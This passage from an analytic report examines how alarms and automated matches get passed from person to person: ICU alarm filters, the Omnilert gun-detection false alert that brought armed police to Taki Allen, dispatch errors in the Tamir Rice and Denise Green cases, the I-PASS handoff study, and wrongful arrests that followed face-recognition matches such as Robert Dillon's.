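Hospitals can also disagree about which alarms are unimportant. A San Francisco hospital silenced the alarm for accelerated ventricular rhythm because it was nearly always false and the rhythm needs no treatment. Deborah Whalen's team in Boston put the same alarm in the most urgent tier so that nurses would look at it immediately. Drew's team questioned why staff should put up with a loud alarm for a harmless event.

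A smaller cut in alarms may change little. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit where new default alarm settings and a training session reduced alarms by about 24% but did not improve nurses' attitudes or safety practices.

Another approach is to have one person filter alerts for others. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) cites a study in which pharmacists reviewed medication alerts before doctors saw them, which raised the share of true alerts from 20.1% to 71%. Doctors see fewer false alerts this way, but the pharmacists still face about four for every true one, so they may become fatigued instead.

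### A trial that counted the harm

Few hospitals measure what they lose when they stop using an alarm. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested this on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne, with alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling leaves a bed or chair. The wards switched at randomly chosen times from normal use to either reduced use or none, and the researchers compared the rates of falls.

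Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians voted to accept up to two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days in exchange for saving the money, staff time and sleep lost to the alarms. With reduced alarm use, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls, and the upper confidence limit of 2.00 just met the committee's standard. With no alarms, the best estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit was 3.68, so the trial could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Patients on those wards reported less sleep disturbance from alarms.

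Wards did not always follow their instructions. Those told to reduce alarms hit the target range in 22 of 45 monthly checks, and those told to eliminate them reached zero in 29 of 45. The result is therefore less certain than the margins suggest. But unlike a hospital that quietly changes its defaults, the committee had to state how many falls it would accept.

### What a higher threshold costs

The same trade-off applies to any system with a threshold. Suppose a ward's warning system sends 1,000 alerts a month at a threshold of 0.5, and 50 of them are true. Staff have time to answer 250 alerts a month and can't tell which are true until they answer them.

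| Threshold | False alerts | True alerts | Share true | True alerts that staff answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 5% | About 13 |
| 0.6 | 450 | 48 | 10% | About 24 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 43 | 18% | 43 |
| 0.8 | 60 | 30 | 33% | 30 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 removes 500 false alerts and loses two true ones. The next step removes 250 and loses five, and the last removes 140 and loses 13. The number of false alerts removed for each true alert lost therefore falls from 250 to 50 to about 11.

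Staff would answer only about 13 of the 50 true alerts at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 they would answer all 43 that the system sends. A cautious committee might still stay at 0.5 because each increase in the threshold loses some true alerts. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 gains nothing, since staff already have time for every alert at 0.7. These figures assume that staff use all their time. If they instead matched their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, they would answer only about three true alerts at 0.5 and ten at 0.8.

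The seven true alerts lost at 0.7 still matter. If each is a cardiac arrest, the ward needs more staff or a better detector. If each is a slow decline, the ward could put the 757 alerts that score between 0.5 and 0.7 on a silent list for someone to read a few times a day. That person could still catch the seven, but later, and the task would be dull.

### Filtering alarms with AI

An AI filter is meant to improve the trade-off between silencing false alarms and missing real ones by rechecking the evidence behind each alarm. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, built one for ventricular tachycardia alarms and tested it on stored recordings from US hospitals. It can keep an alarm, silence it, or defer an uncertain case for review. The user sets a limit on the share of silenced alarms that may be real.

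Unlike most alarm-reduction projects, this one measured missed events. The final test used 482 alarms, of which 137 were real. With the limit at 5%, the filter silenced 74.8% of the false alarms (about 258) and 1.5% of the real ones (about two), averaged over three versions of the model. Raising the limit to 10% increased those shares to about 87% and 9%, which meant silencing about 43 more false alarms and ten more real ones.

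The 10% limit means that at most 10% of silenced alarms are real, but the filter can still silence more than 10% of all real alarms. In a larger set of tests, the 10% setting silenced 690 of 4,323 real alarms, or 16%, because it silenced more than 10,000 alarms in all. At the 5% setting, the share of silenced alarms that were real was 2.6 times as high among alarms without a usable pulse or blood-pressure signal as among alarms with complete signals, a difference that the overall figure does not show. No nurse or patient took part in the tests, and Syed and Yasaei do not consider the filter ready for bedside use.

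Since May 2025, hospitals in Scotland have used Medtronic's AccuRhythm in routine care to filter alerts from heart monitors implanted under the skin. *Use of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Increase Productivity* (Alexander, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) followed 445 patients and found that the number of alerts staff reviewed fell from 4,261 to 2,509.

The filter caused only part of that drop. It removed 1,007 alerts, 29% of those that would otherwise have reached staff. The study describes a full year before and after the switch, but it appeared in April 2026, so the second period must have been shorter. A shorter period would by itself lower the later count, though it doesn't affect the 29%. The study did not assess clinical outcomes, so it can't show whether any of the 1,007 alerts were real. The software has rules meant to limit the risk of removing real alerts, such as always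 passing on those linked to symptoms.

As in San Francisco, a few patients produced most of the alerts; here, 7% of patients accounted for more than 90% of them. Adjusting those patients' devices might have saved staff as much time as the filter did, with less risk to everyone else.

For medication warnings, *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that a machine-learning program called MedGuard sent alerts for only 2.28% of prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 56.55% of those alerts. The high acceptance rate suggests the alerts were useful, but it doesn't show which dangerous prescriptions went through without an alert. *Beyond Human Error* (2026), a review of medication safety in intensive care, concludes that most evidence on such filters comes from simulations. It calls for trials to establish that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered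 ones, the kind of test the Melbourne wards gave their bed alarms.

### Making alarms easier to check

Staff are less likely to ignore alarms if they can check them. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students could look up the data behind each alarm. This greatly reduced the number of true alarms they left unanswered because of earlier false ones. The benefit held when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work the students had.

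The San Francisco monitors each recorded seven heart tracings that could support such a check, but the bedside screen displayed only two. With all seven, the nurse scientists could settle 94% of the alarms. When a patient brushed their teeth, the movement could make six tracings look like a deadly rhythm while the seventh, often off screen, showed a normal heartbeat. Drew and colleagues recommended a way to bring up all seven in a single step. A button that plays the seconds before and after the flagged frame could similarly help a school's reviewer, since those seconds may show the boy opening the umbrella.

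## Passing the alert to dispatchers and officers

Police may act on a false alert even after a reviewer has rejected it, because the people who send the officers may never hear of the reviewer's decision. This happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. Gun-detection software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos after football practice. Staff decided within two minutes that Allen had no gun, and they cancelled the alert. Police arrived seventeen minutes later and drew their guns.

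### From the camera to the patrol car

Baltimore County's schools use Omnilert, which searches images from thousands of existing school cameras for objects that look like guns. Omnilert employees review each alert first and forward the plausible ones to the district's safety staff, who either validate the alert and notify the police or cancel it. Principals and other administrators get copies of alerts and cancellations. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), these copies are only for awareness.

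The table combines the district's timeline with findings by Maryland's education inspector general, as The Baltimore Banner reported them.

| Time | Sender | What the sender knew | What the next person received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's reviewers | The image looked to them like a gun | The image, a short video and the camera's location |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police school-safety facilitator | They had looked and found no gun | A cancellation by text message |
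| 7:17 | Principal | The original video, but not the cancellation | A report of the alert, to the police officer assigned to the school |
| After 7:17 | School's police officer, then the local precinct | The principal's report | "Suspicious person with a weapon", the report that brought the first officer at 7:23 |

The principal's mistake is understandable. The alert arrived as a text message with a link to the video, and the principal paused the video to enlarge the picture of Allen's hand. Investigators found that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the later text cancelling the alert, which other people had already rejected. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the school grounds.

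The message then became more certain as people passed it on. A spokesperson for Omnilert described the original image as showing "what appeared to be a firearm". The patrol officers heard that there was a person with a weapon, which sounds like a witness's report, although the only evidence was a camera image. The school's own police officer had called it in on the principal's word, which probably made the report even more believable.

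The age of the alert also mattered. If the safety staff had validated it, they would have notified the police at about 7:06, so a first call at 7:17 was odd. A dispatcher who knew that the image was taken at 7:04 would have had a reason to ask what had happened since then.

Fifteen people received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. One of the three people who cancelled it worked with the police. At least one person in policing therefore knew about the cancellation 11 minutes before the principal raised the alarm, but someone else answered the precinct's phone.

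Investigators also could not establish how well the district had prepared its staff. The district said administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but it supplied no attendance logs. Staff had held only a few meetings about the alerts, and nobody had received individual training. The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, train senior staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that all recipients see alerts in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025.

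### Where the accounts conflict

The district's spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by contacting the school's police officer. Three days after the incident, the same spokesperson said that administrators should deal directly with the central security office, The Baltimore Banner reported. The spokesperson had days to check the rule and still got it wrong, so a principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun could too.

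The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had worked as designed. This defence is fair for the first two minutes, when the software flagged a doubtful case and people rejected it. It is weaker for the next 17 minutes, because the text messages that made the cancellation easy to miss were part of the same system.

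Parker and Pryce, in *Baltimore calls for more AI oversight after county student falsely detained*, quote the police department's defence that its officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be true of the officers who went to the school, but it doesn't explain why the department gave them that information when its own facilitator had helped to cancel the alert.

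People also disagree about the picture. Omnilert's spokesperson said the object still looked like a gun to most people, even when they knew it wasn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and to him it looked like a bag of chips. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than to the bag alone. Omnilert has not released the image, citing its privacy policy.

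Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, believes that race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not consider race or gender. That reasoning is incomplete, because software can make more mistakes about one racial group than another without using race as an input. To check for this, an investigator would need to compare error rates between groups. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported white students, which an investigator could not determine by testing the software.

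Allen and his teammates sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Some of the best-known details of the case come only from their complaint, and no court has ruled on them. For example, the students allege that the principal sent the school's officer a screenshot of the original alert and that the officer forwarded it to the police, according to *Omnilert Litigation* by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students. The district's timeline records only that the principal "contacted" the officer and that the officer "called" the precinct.

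How to fix the process depends partly on whether the precinct had the screenshot or only a phone call. Nobody there could have examined the evidence if all they had was a call. Somebody with the screenshot could have looked at the object in Allen's hand, but wouldn't have seen later updates to the alert, because the screenshot would have looked the same at 7:17 as at 7:04.

*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the students also allege the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. Even if it did, the score may not have been calibrated, and the principal and the police may not have seen it.

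The complaint gives the fullest description of the stop. According to its account, as summarised by Simpson (2026) in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched all four boys. After they found no weapon, one officer allegedly said, "It's the Omnilert." If so, at least one officer knew by then where the report had come from. It matters more whether the officers knew this on the way to the school, when they could still have changed how they approached the boys.

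### Why "did not need police" does not mean "false"

According to the inspector general's figures on the district's other alerts, as reported by Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that the company forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required staff to notify the police. If the two figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects required a call to the police.

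The students' lawyers cite the inspector general's report to claim that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. But some of the alerts that did not need police showed replica weapons or objects that staff had good reason to inspect. The software may have correctly flagged an object that looked like a gun even when staff were right that nobody needed to call the police.

Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, has had no false positives, its security director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner. Yet he described contacting parents when the system flagged children playing with toy weapons, so he presumably counts a toy gun as a correct detection. Two people could report error rates of nearly zero and nearly 100% from the same alert log, depending on whether they count toy guns as errors.

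A police response doesn't show that an alert was true. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students while officers searched the building and found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

The figure is still useful to someone who receives an alert before the safety staff have reviewed it. At 7:04 the Kenwood principal was looking at a kind of alert that had required the police less than once in 100 times. If the alert had included that figure, the principal would have had a good reason to wait for the safety staff's decision or keep trying to reach them.

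### Two earlier cases

Emergency staff were failing to pass on callers' doubts long before schools bought gun detectors. In November 2014, a man called the emergency line in Cleveland, Ohio, to report someone in a park pointing a pistol at people. He said that the gun was "probably fake" and that the person was probably a juvenile. The call-taker left both remarks out of the typed notes. Working from those notes, the dispatcher told officers about a male who kept pulling out a gun and pointing it at people.

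The officers drove to within a few feet of Tamir Rice, who was 12 and had a replica gun that fired plastic pellets. One of them, Timothy Loehmann, shot him within two seconds of arriving, and Rice died the next day.

The caller was guessing, so the officers could not have treated the gun as harmless. But even a guess would have given them a reason to stop farther away, get behind cover and talk to the boy first. They never learned of the caller's doubt, because the person who turned the call into a few typed lines left it out.

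The other case began in 2009, when a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of the number plate on Denise Green's Lexus. The wrong number belonged to a stolen vehicle. The officers in the camera car could not read the plate in the blurred photograph. They radioed the camera's reading, and the dispatcher confirmed that the number was on the stolen list, but for a GMC truck. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who had heard the exchange, then saw Green's car.

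Kim stopped the car without checking the whole plate. The appeals court recounts in Justia's *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francis, et al* (2014) that several officers held Green at gunpoint, handcuffed her and forced her to her knees. They detained her for up to 20 minutes and let her go only after someone ran the correct plate. Green had complied throughout, according to Willamette Law Online's *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014).

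The dispatcher had checked only whether the number was on the list and had no way to tell whether the camera had read the plate correctly. An officer who heard "confirmed" could easily think the camera's reading had been checked. The dispatcher's answer also mentioned a truck, which was evidence against the match because Green was not driving one.

The police knew that plate readers made such mistakes, and Techdirt's *Another Bogus Hit From A License Plate Reader Results In Another Citizen* (2014) quotes the court's statement that nobody disputed this. The department had no rule about who should check a match when one officer received it and another made the stop. Kim took the camera operators' silence to mean that they had verified the plate. According to *License plate reader's mistake leads to excessive force claims*, the parties disputed whether this assumption was reasonable or Kim should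 have checked the plate himself.

The trial judge called the stop a good-faith mistake and dismissed Green's case. In May 2014 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision and held that a jury should decide whether the police had violated her rights. The city settled before a jury could decide.

Green's lawyer said plate readers could be wrong up to 8% of the time, according to ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*. If that means 8% of all plates read, the share of stolen-car matches that are wrong could be very different, because it also depends on what share of the passing cars are stolen.

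### What a dispatcher's words do to an officer's decision

The false report about Rice led Paul Taylor, a police officer turned criminologist, to test how much such errors matter. His paper, *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2020), describes a randomised experiment in which 306 serving officers responded to a scene in a firearms simulator. They came from 18 agencies in two states, according to an article reposted on dagblog. Most were male patrol officers who had volunteered, according to Police1.

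Every officer heard that there was a "possible trespass in progress". Some also heard that the subject appeared to be holding a gun, and others that he appeared to be holding a phone. They then faced a man who behaved ambiguously until he pulled something out.

When the man pulled out a phone, 62% of the officers who expected a gun shot him, compared with 6% of those who expected a phone, according to Inlander's *Study*. The man and the phone were the same for both groups, so the dispatcher's sentence accounted for the difference of 56 percentage points, apart from chance differences between the groups.

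Taylor's explanation, in Forensic Magazine's *Incorrect Dispatch Information Linked to Deadly Force*, is that people hold on to their first understanding of an event and look for evidence that confirms it, especially when events are unfamiliar or move quickly. An officer who expects a gun sees a man take his hand out of his pocket and thinks he is drawing one.

In a small study, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming*, Forepaugh (2020) similarly concluded that the threat in a dispatch message affected officers' decisions more than the suspect's race did. He called the analysis preliminary and limited the conclusion to the simulations he used.

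Officers in Taylor's experiment heard only that the man "appeared" to be holding a gun, and most of them still shot him. This suggests that a single mild qualifier in an alert would give little protection, much as readers in the experiments on statistics overlooked the word "estimated". Taylor did not test a flat statement that the man had a gun, though, so the qualifier may have helped a little.

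The comparison between the groups is much more reliable than either percentage by itself, because officers were assigned messages at random. The 62% does not give the chance that an officer will shoot an unarmed person after a false report, since Taylor designed the scene to be hard to judge and officers in a simulator know that nobody can die. At Kenwood, nobody fired, although the officers arrived expecting a weapon.

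The experiment shows that a wrong report can make officers shoot by mistake, but it did not test whether stating the report's source and weaknesses, such as "camera software, one image, no witness", would reduce those mistakes. It also did not test the effect of reporting a gun and then correcting the report while officers were on their way. If people hold on to their first understanding as firmly as Taylor thinks, a correction may undo only part of the harm, so it is safer to include the doubt in the first message.

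### The I-PASS study

Hospitals have the best evidence on how to pass on a message without losing important parts of it, because doctors hand over their patients at the end of every shift. I-PASS is a set order for that conversation, named after its five steps. The doctor going off shift covers illness severity, a patient summary, an action list for the next doctor, and situation awareness, which means what might go wrong and how to respond. The last step is synthesis by the receiver, in which the next doctor repeats the main points in their own words.

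Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, studied nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada before and after they adopted the handoff programme. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and errors that harmed patients fell from 4.7 to 3.3. The handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient, almost exactly as long as before.

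The study compared each hospital before and after the change, with no control group, so something else might have improved care. However, the rate of unpreventable harm barely changed, which counts against the idea that patients were less ill afterwards. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine sites. Hospitals also gave their doctors workshops, practice sessions and feedback from senior staff who watched their handovers, so the study can't separate the effect of the five headings from the effect of the training.

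That matters if a police force or school district hopes to get the same result by printing a card. The Kenwood district already had a written procedure, but investigators could not verify who had been trained in it.

### Repeating the message back

The last step of I-PASS is a form of read-back, in which the receiver repeats the message and the sender corrects any mistakes. Pilots and air-traffic controllers do this with clearances. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger and colleagues (2004) asked people who took laboratory results by phone to repeat them. In 822 calls, the read-back exposed 29 errors, or 3.5%. It added a few seconds and let callers correct those errors immediately.

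Read-back works only when the person listening knows what is missing. If the Cleveland call-taker had said "a male with a gun, pointing it at people", the caller could have answered that he thought it was a fake. The dispatcher could not have made that correction at the next step, because the typed notes omitted the caller's remark. At Kenwood, read-back between the principal and the school's officer would not have helped, because they would have accurately repeated and confirmed an outdated alert.

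The check is therefore most useful at the first handover, where the sender still has the evidence. It also helps if the receiver repeats the doubt along with the claim, as in "Possible gun, seen on camera only, is that right?", so the sender can correct either one.

### Fields for source, status and doubt

A separate field on a dispatch form can make information harder to leave out. For an alert, the form needs fields for at least the source, the current status and the main reason for doubt. The table shows what these fields could have contained in the three cases.

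| | Kenwood | Cleveland | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Camera software, no witness | A caller who could see the boy | Plate reader with an unreadable photograph |
| Status | Cancelled at 7:06 | Nobody had checked | Nobody had read the plate |
| Doubt | Safety staff saw no gun | Gun "probably fake", probably a juvenile | The stolen vehicle was a truck, and this was a car |
| What police acted on | A suspicious person with a weapon | A male pulling out a gun | A stolen car |

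In Cleveland and San Francisco, somebody in the chain had the information for every field. At Kenwood, the principal had not seen the cancellation, so he or she could not have filled in the status. But having to write "status: don't know" would have given the dispatcher a reason to call the safety office. Officers could have started driving during the call.

The students' lawyers want dispatchers to verify an alert's status before sending anyone, and want officers to know when a call started with an AI alert. Telling officers has almost no drawbacks. Requiring verification would delay the response to a real gun if the safety staff did not answer the phone, as may have happened when the Kenwood principal tried to reach them.

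Alarm companies already use a similar field. The Monitoring Association, their trade body in the United States, published a standard in 2023 for grading burglar alarms from 0 to 4 before passing them to the police. A 0 means that nobody needs to call the police, and a 4 means that there is a threat to life. One number is easy to say over the radio, but this one combines how likely a crime is with how serious it would be. For a blurred picture of a possible gun, a single grade can't show both that the evidence is weak and that the threat would be grave.

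Fields can also fail through habit. If the doubt field defaults to "unverified", most alerts will arrive marked that way, and the word will become another routine caveat. A call-taker with someone shouting down the line may not stop to type anything more specific. The field could be made mandatory, but some people would then type a full stop just to send the form.

### One owner for each alert

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, and any of them could have called the police. The alternative is to make one named person responsible for deciding whether to pass an alert on and for answering questions about it until it is closed. Anyone else with concerns goes to that person. The San Francisco police had no such rule, so the camera operators could leave the check to Kim while Kim assumed they had done it.

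Charles County comes close to this. Its Omnilert alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them before involving the police. Stoddard said that "principals are not security experts" and that sending alerts to fewer people prevents miscommunication. When the team needs to identify a student, it sends the principal a picture. Baltimore County's spokesperson pointed out that its district is much larger, which may make it harder for one office to handle every alert.

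Stoddard's experience is the only evidence here, and a district that has not had an incident like Kenwood's may have been lucky. The arrangement also depends on one person or office being available. A principal who has seen what looks like a gun and can't reach the owner of the alert should have someone else to call. A district could name a deputy and publish a number that somebody always answers. It could also let the principal call the police directly after a set time, as long as the principal says the alert is unconfirmed.

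Sending alerts to fewer people also leaves fewer people who might catch a mistake. If the security team wrongly cancels a true alert, a principal who never saw it can't object. Baltimore County's system gave the principal a chance to object, which might have saved lives if the alert had been true and the security team had wrongly cancelled it. The inspector general asked the district to review the number of recipients but did not recommend removing principals.

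### What may carry over to policing

Much of I-PASS would fit an alert, because an officer also needs to know how serious the threat might be, what the evidence is, what to do and what might turn out differently. The part about contingencies looks especially useful because it turns doubt into something the officer can act on. "If he's holding food, nobody else has seen a gun" is easier to use on arrival than a percentage.

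Other conditions differ. Doctors had two and a half minutes per patient, while a dispatcher may have ten seconds. The doctors worked in the same hospital, had the same training and could open the patient's chart if they doubted the summary. The Kenwood alert passed from a company to a school district and then to a police force, and the patrol officers had only the words they heard. Doctors also hand over patients every day, so the routine becomes automatic, while a principal might report a gun alert to the police once in a career.

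Neither hospital study can show whether these methods would keep officers from shooting someone by mistake. Researchers could test this in Taylor's simulator by sending one group of officers to a scene after the message "suspicious person with a weapon" and another group to the same scene after "possible gun on a school camera, no witness, staff checking now". They would have to test both messages with the person holding a gun in some trials and a phone in others, because a message that prevents mistaken shootings might also make officers slower to protect themselves.

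## Turning a computer match into grounds for arrest

Officers answering a gun alert have minutes to check it, but a detective with a face-recognition match may have months. The detective can look for an alibi and show photographs to witnesses, and usually asks a judge for a warrant before arresting someone in another town. American law requires probable cause for a warrant, meaning enough evidence to reasonably believe that this person committed the crime. These checks should make false matches easier to catch, but Robert Dillon, the Florida man with the "93% match", was still arrested eight months after the match.

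### From a photograph of a screen to a warrant

Dillon sued the police in June 2026. His lawyers, some of them from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), set out the paper trail in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July. The complaint is one side's account. It quotes police notes and the warrant application, which a court can easily check, but it makes other claims "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but can't yet prove.

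In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. An officer used a phone to photograph a computer screen showing the restaurant's surveillance footage. In these pictures, the man's face is blurry, partly in shadow and turned to one side. The lawyers believe Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, sent the pictures to neighbouring police forces, although he had the footage itself.

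James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, put the pictures through a face-recognition program and emailed O'Connell the result on 15 December. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. That number was a similarity score, not a probability. The lawyers believe that Walters did not mention in the email how many other candidates the program had returned, how they had scored or how poor the pictures were. They also believe that he did not warn in it that the result was only a lead.

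They allege all this on information and belief, so they may not have seen the email. If the email did contain a caveat, O'Connell did not pass it on, and a better email template at the sheriff's office would not have helped.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell never recorded the call in the case file.

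In January 2024 another officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs. She picked Dillon's and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Two days later, a search of automatic plate readers found no trace of Dillon's two vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days before and after it. The file then has no entries for six months. On 31 July O'Connell applied for a warrant, and a judge signed it the next day.

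The table compares what the complaint says O'Connell knew with what he told the judge.

| Subject | What O'Connell knew | What the application said |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | Poor pictures, and a department policy that treats results only as leads | "A 93% match on facial features" |
| The manager | She had been busy and had not heard everything the man said to the girl | She gave "a similar suspect description as the victim" |
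| The man's habits | The manager called him a regular customer, and Dillon lived 300 miles away | Nothing |
| Plate readers | No record of Dillon's vehicles | Nothing |
| Dillon's answer | A denial and a description of his scar | Nothing |
| Line-up | The manager saw the photographs one at a time, then all together | "Sequential" |

The plate search was independent of the face match, and its result counted in Dillon's favour, though it could not have cleared him because he might have borrowed a car or the cameras might have missed his. If the readers recorded 70% of visiting cars (an invented figure), finding neither vehicle would cut the odds that Dillon had driven one of them there to less than a third of what they had been.

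Police arrested Dillon at his home on 26 August 2024, in front of his wife. He spent a night in jail, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later.

*Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (Hipos and Yu, 2026) reports that the Jacksonville Beach police and the Jacksonville sheriff both told ABC News they could not comment. The complaint quotes an earlier police statement that only the State Attorney's Office, the local prosecutor, decides whether to go ahead with a warrant. That is a weak defence if the prosecutor, like the judge, never heard about the plate search. The ACLU of Florida's case page, *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), last updated in June, lists no rulings.

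### Why the line-up repeated the error

The witness's identification depended on the computer match, although the judge appeared to have two separate pieces of evidence. The application even pointed out that the manager had picked the "same subject" as the face search.

A face search can return an innocent lookalike even when the culprit is not in the database. Jacksonville Today's *Faulty facial recognition leads to lawsuit after Jacksonville Beach arrest* (2026) identifies the program in Dillon's case as the one the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida, though the amended complaint does not name the program Walters used. The Pinellas database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

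Police then build a line-up around the person the program suggested. They add "fillers", people they know to be innocent, and choose them for their resemblance to the suspect. The suspect is there because he looks like the culprit, so fillers chosen to look like him will tend to look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit perfectly and picks the closest face will therefore pick the suspect, even if he is innocent.

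The value of a line-up depends on how much more often witnesses pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time, and the suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty before the line-up.

| How police found the suspect | Chance that a witness picks him if he is innocent | Chance that he is guilty once a witness picks him |
|---|---|---|
| A tip unrelated to his looks | 17% (one in six) | 35% |
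| A face search | 70% | 11% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a confident witness can add almost nothing to the evidence. In the second row, the line-up raises the chance of guilt by one percentage point, but a judge who treats it as independent corroboration will think it raises it by much more.

The ACLU's complaint goes slightly too far when it says that such a line-up "merely repeats" the match. A witness may remember something that the camera missed, such as a scar, and reject everyone, which would be useful evidence that the program was wrong. The manager in Dillon's case had also seen the man several times before, so she was not relying only on one night. But she knew him as a regular, which made a man from Fort Myers a very unlikely suspect.

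Police could look for fillers who resemble the culprit as closely as the suspect does. But police must know that a filler is innocent, which rules out the obvious source, the program's own list of candidates, because one of them might be the culprit.

### How other matches became arrests

Police relied on an even weaker witness in an earlier Detroit case. They arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop, after a face search and a line-up. The person who picked his photograph worked in security for the shop and had seen only video of the theft. The face search and the line-up therefore relied on the same footage, and neither drew on an eyewitness's memory of the thief.

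Some detectives skip the witness and compare the faces themselves. In Fargo, North Dakota, a face search suggested that a bank-fraud suspect might be Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A detective looked at a photograph of Lipps and decided that she resembled the suspect. Lipps had never been to North Dakota before her arrest. The detective had confirmed only that the program had found a similar face, which is what it was meant to do. Comparing faces is hard for trained people too. The Dillon complaint cites an average error rate of about 30% for professional face examiners in simulated versions of the task.

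The case of Kimberlee Williams, from Oklahoma, shows how police records can omit that a suspect's name came from software. In a letter to a Maryland police chief, the ACLU (2026) traces the omission to two memos that a bank's fraud investigator wrote ten days apart in March 2020. In the first, the investigator told police in one county that face-recognition software had suggested Williams. In the second, the investigator told police in two other counties that "the impostor was recognized as Kimberlee Williams". A detective copied that phrase into a police report, where it reads as though a person had recognized her.

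A detective from the first county later emailed colleagues that it was unclear how the bank had identified Williams, and that someone should check separately. One of the detectives who had received the second memo was copied on the email, but the ACLU found no sign that she followed up. Williams spent six months in jail. An officer who doesn't know that a program was involved won't know to apply a rule about face-recognition evidence.

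In Jacksonville in 2015, police had a poor photograph of a man selling $50 worth of crack cocaine. The program gave Willie Lynch a low score as a match, but an analyst sent detectives his picture and criminal history and named him as the likely culprit. She later testified that she did not understand how the program worked. The detectives never received the other candidates' photographs, and Lynch could not get enough material before his trial to challenge the search. Another candidate who looked more like the seller would have been valuable evidence for him, but he had no way to find out whether there was one. A jury convicted him, and unlike the people in the other cases, he has not been cleared.

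A false face match also led British police to arrest a man named Alvi Choudhury. Police in Britain usually don't need a warrant to arrest someone they reasonably suspect of a crime, so telling judges more about face searches does little for people in his position. Any check has to happen inside the police force before officers set out to make an arrest.

### Why the known cases give no error rate

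According to the Dillon complaint, 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States have followed a false face match. Dillon's lawyers told News4JAX the number was more than two dozen (*Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO*, 2026). The numbers differ partly because nobody keeps an official list, and whoever counts has to decide how much the match was to blame for each arrest.

Both figures are minimums. Kimberlee Williams went to jail in 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. Two months after the complaint appeared, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) described a Jacksonville supermarket manager whom the complaint does not name among its cases. Others may have pleaded guilty to avoid a longer sentence. Some may never have learned that a program had picked them out, which Williams could not have learned from her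 police report.

To get an error rate, a researcher would also need to know how many people police have arrested after a face match. Fifteen mistakes would be a rate of 1.5% if there had been 1,000 such arrests, and 0.015% if there had been 100,000. No national count exists, so neither critics nor police can use the 15 cases to show how often the method is wrong.

The complaint also says that in more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. This figure doesn't measure how often witnesses shown an innocent lookalike pick him, because when a witness rejects the lookalike, there is often no arrest and so no case to count.

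The cases are better evidence of how errors happen than of how often they happen. Dillon, Lipps and both Williamses lived in different states, and different police forces pursued them, yet in each case someone treated a resemblance as confirmation of the match. That is a good reason to change the procedure, even without knowing how often it fails.

### Testing "investigative lead only"

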